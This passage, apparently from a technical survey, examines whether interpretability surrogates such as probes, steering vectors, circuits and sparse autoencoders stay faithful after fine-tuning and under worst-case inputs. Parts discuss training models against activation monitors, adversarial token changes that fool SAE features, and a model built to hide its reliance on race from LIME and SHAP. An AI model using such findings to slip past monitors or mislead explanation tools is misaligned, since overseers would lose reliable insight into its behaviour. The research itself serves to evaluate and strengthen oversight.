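Most of the available figures on steering vectors measure transfer from tuned models back to base models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve a model's mathematical performance and swapped them between versions of the same model. Vectors from instruction-tuned versions gave base models only 28% to 38% of the gain they got from their own vectors. Vectors from versions specialised in mathematics gave one base model 32% of that gain and another 74%. The vectors evidently keep some of their meaning, but a developer who assumed that they work equally well in a related model could overestimate their effect by a factor of up to about three.

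Fine-tuning can even give a vector an effect it did not have before. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studied backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. The researchers found a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that causes backtracking when added to the distilled reasoning model, but not when added to Llama itself. Steering experiments on the base model would therefore not have revealed what the direction does after tuning.

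### New mechanisms or old ones

How long a surrogate stays faithful depends partly on whether fine-tuning builds new mechanisms or adjusts existing ones. Tsatsos summarises the main circuit studies. Samyak Jain and colleagues reported in 2023 that, in small models trained on artificial tasks, fine-tuning makes a small addition to existing capabilities and leaves them largely intact. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced how a base model keeps track of which object belongs to which entity. They found that the same components do this job in the fine-tuned version, only more strongly. However, Hoang Cuong Nguyen and colleagues found in 2026 that how a model computes refusal depends on the training method, and that some methods produce a distinct mechanism.

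When fine-tuning reuses a network's components, some surrogates stay more faithful than others. When the earlier example network changed from $3a - b$ to $3a - 3b$, it kept both components and their roles. A circuit that lists $a$ and $b$ would still be correct, and a probe that reads $b$ would still work, but a surrogate that predicts the effect of ablating $b$ would be wrong by a factor of three. If fine-tuning only strengthens a circuit, the old surrogate can still help locate the relevant components, but its predictions about interventions may be wrong.

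*Steering Awareness* (2025) used LoRA to train a language model to detect when someone had added a vector to its activations. The researchers fitted one surrogate to the model before tuning and another after, each a simple formula that predicts how an added vector changes a later layer. The two surrogates were about equally accurate (the cosine similarity between predicted and actual changes was 0.79 before tuning and 0.83 after), but they predicted changes in different directions. Injecting the change predicted for the base model into the tuned model did not trigger detection, whereas injecting the change predicted for the tuned model did. The researchers conclude that tuning redirected an existing pathway and did not build a new one. Even so, the base model's surrogate could not explain the new behaviour.

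*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) finds that, in models trained on artificial grammars, fine-tuning suppresses a behaviour quickly while the representations drift slowly. If language models behave similarly, a probe trained before fine-tuning may still detect a capability that the tuned model no longer displays.

### One dictionary for two models

Instead of reusing an old dictionary, researchers can fit one to both models at once. This is called a crosscoder, and comparing models in this way is known as model diffing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, define the activation of feature $j$ as

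$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\big)$$

where $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$ are the two models' activations on the same token. The feature has one strength but two decoder directions, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, which help to reconstruct the two activations. If the base direction has a length of almost zero, the feature looks like something that chat training created. Researchers had found many such features, including some for refusal.

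Many of them turned out to be artefacts of the sparsity penalty, which in the standard crosscoder is

$$\mu \sum_j f_j\,\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

The first artefact is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, the feature's activation is 1, and $\mu = 0.1$. If we use half the squared error for each model, the best length $n$ for the base direction minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 - n)^2 + 0.1n$, which gives $n = 0$. The same calculation for the chat model gives 0.9. In the crosscoder, the concept then appears to be new to the chat model, although the base model already had a weak version of it.

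The second artefact is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for the two models. If the concept has strength 1 in both models, a shared feature with two directions of length 1 adds $2\mu$ to the penalty. Two separate features with one such direction each also add $2\mu$ in total, so the penalty does not favor merging them. One of the two then looks specific to the chat model.

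To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues estimated how strongly each supposedly new feature's chat direction was present in the base model's activations. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, most of the features that looked specific to the chat model were also present in the base model. They largely fixed this by replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest feature activations in each batch of tokens. BatchTopK doesn't shrink short directions, and a shared feature takes up only one of the limited places in the batch, instead of the two that separate features would need.

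A crosscoder needs activations from the tuned model, so its success doesn't show that an old surrogate still works. It is more useful for deciding which old labels to check. Crosscoder artefacts also affect the debate about mechanisms, because they make tuning appear to create more new features than it does.

### Reinforcement learning and narrow tuning

Most of this evidence concerns ordinary instruction tuning and distillation, in open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Much less of it covers long reinforcement learning runs, which developers now use heavily to teach reasoning. Tsatsos had planned to include models trained only by reinforcement learning, but these had changed too little to test anything. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation.

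Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model through training on mathematics. Large changes were confined to about ten features, mostly in late layers and mostly related to formatting, such as the breaks between steps. When the researchers steered the original model by adding the strengthened features, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. The share that was correct in any format changed much less. That share did rise from 30.0% to 40.8% when they extended the training by 2,000 steps, but steering could not reproduce most of the reasoning gain. The researchers fitted their SAE to activations from both the original model and all the later checkpoints, so they did not test whether an SAE fitted before training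 would have stayed faithful afterwards.

Ravulapalli and Chadha's study of coding did test an old surrogate, a probe that lost accuracy. But the study covers only one training run, and another part of the paper reports no clear trend for a refitted probe, so we don't know how much of the loss a new probe would share. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Rotating the new activations corrected only about half of the drift. These results suggest that heavy training can ruin a surrogate, but they don't show how often this happens in large reasoning models.

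Fine-tuning a model to learn one specific thing can change its activations in a simple way. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained student models on number sequences written by a steered model. Within 1,000 steps, the change in the students' activations aligned with the steering vector, with a similarity above 0.5 for every trait tested. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained a model on narrow harmful data, recorded how its activations differed from the base model's, and added the difference to the base model. The base model then misbehaved in unrelated areas too.

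If tuning added a fixed vector $v$ to every activation, a probe's score would change by $w \cdot v$ on every input. The probe would still rank inputs in the same order, but its threshold would be wrong, and resetting the threshold would repair it completely. Something similar happens when developers train a model against a fixed probe. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), harmful responses moved across the probe's boundary but remained separable from harmless ones. A fixed shift is too simple a model of ordinary updates. Among Shire and Kim's 120 layer-level comparisons where the false-alarm rate clearly moved, the shift in the average score predicted the change to within a factor of 1.5 in only 27%. Allowing for a change in spread as well raised this to 86%.

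### Whether re-optimisation is to blame

If surrogates fail because training re-optimises the network, changes to the weights that optimise nothing new should do less harm. Quantisation is a natural comparison, since it rounds the weights to save memory. Duan's results fit the prediction:

| Change to the model | Median change in AUC | Cases where AUC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard quantisation | −0.002 | 1.5% |
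| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | −0.057 | 53.8% |

However, rounding may also move the activations less than tuning does. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to make random weight changes that move the activations as far as tuning does.

The evidence is mixed on whether a surrogate degrades most when training targets the property it describes. Tuning a model to remove personal information did the most damage to Duan's probes for personal information, but safety tuning left the probes for refusal fairly stable. Across all updates, the median AUC fell by 0.089 for personal information and 0.005 for refusal. This 17-fold difference is partly due to the AUC scale, because the refusal probes started at 0.993, where a real loss of separation barely lowers the AUC. If the scores are normally distributed, the gap between the two classes shrank by about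 31% for personal information and 8% for refusal. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), which used the same set of prompts as Duan's refusal probes, found that ordinary probes lost about 8 to 10 points of AUC on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after brief refusal training.

In the most direct comparison, Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral-7B base model on either general instructions or safety data for the same number of steps, then measured the factor by which a harmfulness probe's false-alarm rate differed from its target. The table gives the typical factor across layers.

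| Training data | After 25 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Safety data, first set | 10.4 | 4.6 |
| Safety data, second set | 13.6 | 6.7 |

The second safety set overlaps with the test prompts, but the first shows the same pattern. At the layer where they examined the cause, 25 steps of fine-tuning on general instructions moved the average harmless activation by 29 units, but only about 0.04 units along the probe's direction. The first safety set moved it by 51 units, with about 2.1 units along that direction. Movement along the probe's direction mattered more than the total distance moved.

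The false-alarm rate was further from its target after 25 training steps than after 100 on all three datasets, so a developer also can't assume that an old threshold is safe just because a training run was short.

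## Searches for the inputs on which surrogates fail worst

Most of the fidelity scores so far are averages, and a surrogate with a good average can still fail badly on a few inputs. In a worst-case evaluation, the researcher looks for those inputs by measuring how much the surrogate and the network disagree on a large set of inputs, and reports the largest disagreements beside the mean. Rare failures matter a lot to a developer who uses the surrogate as a safety check, because some users will look for inputs that get past it, but they may not matter to someone who wants a rough picture of how the network works.

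### Published circuits

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published circuits this way:

- The recipient circuit is the one in GPT-2 Small that names the recipient of a gift.
- The docstring circuit is in a small transformer without MLPs, which has to name the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function.
- The greater-than circuit is also in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence about a dispute that lasted from 1694 to "16", the network has to continue with two digits above 94.

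They ablated every connection outside the circuit by setting it to its value on a second prompt, then measured the KL divergence between the network's predictions and the circuit's. If the network is certain of one token, a divergence of 0.59 means the circuit gives that token a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 means a probability of about 1 in 7,000. In the matched rows of the table, the second prompt shares most details with the first, such as the gift and the place. In the free rows, it can be any prompt for the same task.

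| Circuit | Second prompt | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Recipient | Free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | Free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | Free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The failures occur on ordinary-looking prompts. In one matched pair, Jacob gives a necklace to Stephen, and the network predicts "Stephen" while the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob".

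How many standard deviations a circuit's worst case is from its mean is a poor guide to how serious the failure is. With matched prompts, the worst case is 8.5 standard deviations above the mean for the greater-than circuit and 9.2 for the docstring circuit. But the greater-than circuit's worst divergence, 0.60, is about the same as the recipient circuit's average.

The published account of the recipient circuit does not involve the gift or the place, so changing them in the second prompt should make little difference. But the mean divergence rose from 0.59 to 5.15 in the free rows, so the circuit does badly on typical pairs as well as rare ones. Some of this increase may come from the ablation itself, since later layers receive a mixture of activations from two unrelated sentences.

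The worst cases can also show where to look for missing components. With free pairing, six of the ten worst pairs for the recipient circuit involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the network outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The other four, including the very worst, involved a basketball, so romantic contexts do not explain all ten. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same second prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit often predicted "file" even though the first prompt did not contain it.

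These tests sampled prompts at random, and random sampling can bound a percentile of the error but not its maximum. The chance that $n$ independent samples all miss the worst 1% of inputs is $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 299$. The largest error among 299 samples therefore has more than a 95% chance of reaching the 99th percentile. It would take about 3 million samples to have the same chance of finding a failure that affects one input in a million. The million pairs in each row of the free results provide less assurance than a million independent samples would, because they combine only 1,000 first prompts with 1,000 second prompts.

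### Proofs that cover a whole region

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has sampled. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits that satisfy

$$\max_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta$$

where $f_G$ is the network, $f_C$ is the circuit, $\mathcal{Z}$ contains every input within a small distance of some chosen images, and $\delta$ is the tolerated difference. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and use verification software to check whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than $\delta$. Starting from the full network, they remove one component at a time and keep each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

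The usual method makes the same removals but checks them only on sampled images. Its circuits stayed within the tolerance across the whole region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the image collection. The certified circuits always did, by construction, and were slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, for example, they had about 19 components instead of 16. But finding a certified circuit took about 50 minutes on average, compared with a quarter of a second for the usual method. All the networks were small image classifiers, and current verification software cannot handle large language models. The guarantee also covers only the immediate neighbourhood of the chosen images.

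Proofs can also measure how much an explanation leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method called compact proofs, which uses an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Suppose the explained part of a network favours the right answer by 5 points. If the unexplained part can shift that margin by at most 2 points either way, the right answer still wins by at least 3. If it can shift the margin by up to 6, the proof guarantees nothing, even if the network is always right in practice. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) similarly found that proofs that simplify one of a network's matrices gave tighter bounds when the matrix was closer to its simplified form.

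Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that changing a few of the examples used to find a circuit has only a limited effect on which components are selected. They repeat the search many times, randomly deleting most of the examples each time, and keep only the components that almost every search selects. Suppose each example has a 90% chance of deletion and a component appears in more than 95% of searches. If someone changes five examples, all five are deleted in $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of searches, and those searches give the same result as before. The component's share can fall by at most 41 percentage points, so it still appears in more than half of the searches. The guarantee protects against the instability that Méloux and colleagues found, but a stable circuit can still disagree with the network on some inputs.

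### SAE features under small changes to the text

Researchers can also search for small changes to a text that greatly change a surrogate's description of it. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, testing public SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their search could replace or add only one token. They measured concept overlap, the share of the most active features that two texts have in common.

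In the main results, for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, changing a single token reduced a text's overlap with its original version to roughly 20% to 30%. Searching instead for a change that would make the text resemble an unrelated one nearly doubled its overlap with that unrelated text. The search could also switch off about 90% of the individual features selected. It mostly failed to activate the features least active on the original text, probably because many of them never activate on any input.

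The network's own activations seemed much more stable. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to detect a broad property of each text, such as whether it was harmful or about business. After the changes, the share of texts with the property that the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. This comparison favours the network, because one word can change many specific details without changing the general topic. The texts had only 5 to 30 tokens, so some of the lost features may correctly reflect a change in meaning. Li and colleagues checked the models' own summaries of the texts only by hand.

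Their test with synonyms is less open to this objection. Replacing one word with a synonym, without searching for a harmful one, reduced the overlap to between 66% and 73%, but it never switched any of the selected individual features on or off.

### Why a surrogate can be more fragile than the network

An SAE has to decide which features are active, and a tiny change in the activations can reverse a close decision. The toy SAE from the discussion of FVU has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), a bias of (1, 1), and room for one active feature. Two nearby activations give very different results:

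| Activation | Product with (1, 0) | Product with (0.6, 0.8) | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2.4) | 3 | 2.92 | (4, 1) |
| (4, 2.6) | 3 | 3.08 | (2.85, 3.46) |

The activation moves by 0.2, but the reconstruction moves by 2.72 and the concept overlap falls from 100% to zero. The result of a later layer of the network that adds the two numbers would change only from 6.4 to 6.6.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found this problem in SAEs that keep the $k$ features with the highest scores. They measured how often features that are active on a text drop out when it is paraphrased. In GPT-2, features just above the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those furthest above it 0.6%. One rare feature ranked 128th, the last rank kept, and fell to 155th when the sentence was reworded.

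Increasing $k$ made the SAEs reconstruct activations better but made rare features less stable. When $k$ rose from 32 to 128, the chance that a rare feature survived a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%.

Features near the cutoff usually have the lowest activations, so losing one may hardly affect the reconstruction when 128 are active. Concept overlap can exaggerate the change because it counts the lost feature as much as any other. The loss still matters to someone who monitors that feature. Huang and colleagues also note that some rare features may represent wording rather than meaning, and such features should change under a paraphrase.

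Training that simply widened the gap at the cutoff made rare features less stable and raised the reconstruction error fourfold. A more targeted penalty worked better. It keeps a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors when the text is paraphrased. On new texts, the penalty raised the survival rate of rare features in GPT-2 from 46.7% to 55.5% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. The gain was under 2 percentage points on a Qwen model, and the rate fell slightly on Gemma 2 9B.

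### Queries that leave the real data

A worst-case search also has to specify which inputs are allowed. Research on an older kind of surrogate shows that inputs far from real data can cause problems. LIME explains one of a model's predictions by making many altered copies of the input, running the model on them, and fitting a simple linear model to the results. SHAP also relies on altered inputs. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) points out that many of these altered inputs do not resemble any real input.

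Suppose real inputs always have $a = b$, and a model outputs $2a$ on them but zero whenever $a$ and $b$ differ. A surrogate fitted only to copies of real inputs with one of the two numbers changed will always predict zero. It will match the model on every copy but be wrong on nearly every real input. The earlier example, $y = 3a - b$, had the reverse problem, because we could not tell from real inputs what happens when $a$ and $b$ differ.

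*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) used data on criminal defendants to demonstrate the problem. Its model relied on race for real records but behaved differently on altered ones. Once the model could distinguish the two well enough, LIME and SHAP no longer listed race as the most important factor. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats such manipulable explanations as a case of non-identifiability.

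### Fitting a surrogate to its worst case

If averages hide rare failures, an obvious remedy is to fit the surrogate to the worst case. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, choose the surrogate $E$ of a model $B$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\, \ell\big(E(x+\delta),\, B(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

where $\ell$ measures the disagreement and $\Delta$ is a set of allowed shifts. They allow shifts that change a few parts of the input by limited amounts.

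This objective separates the surrogates of $y = 3a - b$ that were tied earlier. If shifts can change $a$ and $b$ by a total of at most 1, a surrogate $wa + vb$ with $w + v = 2$ has a largest error of $|3 - w|$. This is 1 for $2a$, 3 for $2b$, 97 for $100a - 98b$ and zero for the true function. A small worst-case error also limits how wrong the surrogate can be about interventions on the inputs. If $\ell$ is the absolute error and the objective is at most $\epsilon$, the predicted effect of changing one input within the allowed range is wrong by at most $2\epsilon$ on average, because the predictions before and after the change can each be wrong by $\epsilon$.

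Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on a five-layer network, using records of defendants, students and patients. They fitted each surrogate to one group, such as the defendants in one state, and tested it on another. The table shows the share of cases in which the surrogate agreed with the network, first on the original group and then on the new one. MUSE is an earlier method that fits a set of rules.

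| Surrogate | Bail | School graduation | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.57 | 0.81 / 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 / 0.66 | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.83 / 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 / 0.59 | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.79 / 0.61 |
| Robust, one linear model | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.70 / 0.68 |
| Robust, several linear models | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| Robust, several rule sets | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.84 / 0.78 |

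The robust surrogates were fitted using artificial shifts, but they also lost much less fidelity on the new groups, where the differences between populations were real. A surrogate can lose little fidelity and still not be good, though. The single linear model lost none on the school data, but its fidelity of 0.57 in the new district was no better than LIME's.

The robust surrogates made of several models were almost as faithful on average as the older methods. The single linear model had much lower fidelity on the original groups, but that may be because one linear model is too simple for this network. Measuring how much robustness lowers fidelity would require fitting the same kind of surrogate with and without the allowed shifts, which the published comparison does not do.

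The choice of $\Delta$ determines what the surrogate is protected against. Too narrow a choice leaves important failures in place, while too wide a choice may make the surrogate lose accuracy on real inputs to handle ones that never occur. Bushnaq and colleagues face the same choice when they train their decomposition against the most damaging ablations. Worst-case fitting also assumes that the network stays fixed. When developers train a network against a monitor of its activations, the network can change in ways that make the monitor less reliable. This is the closest parallel to Lucas's argument, in which people adjust to a new policy.
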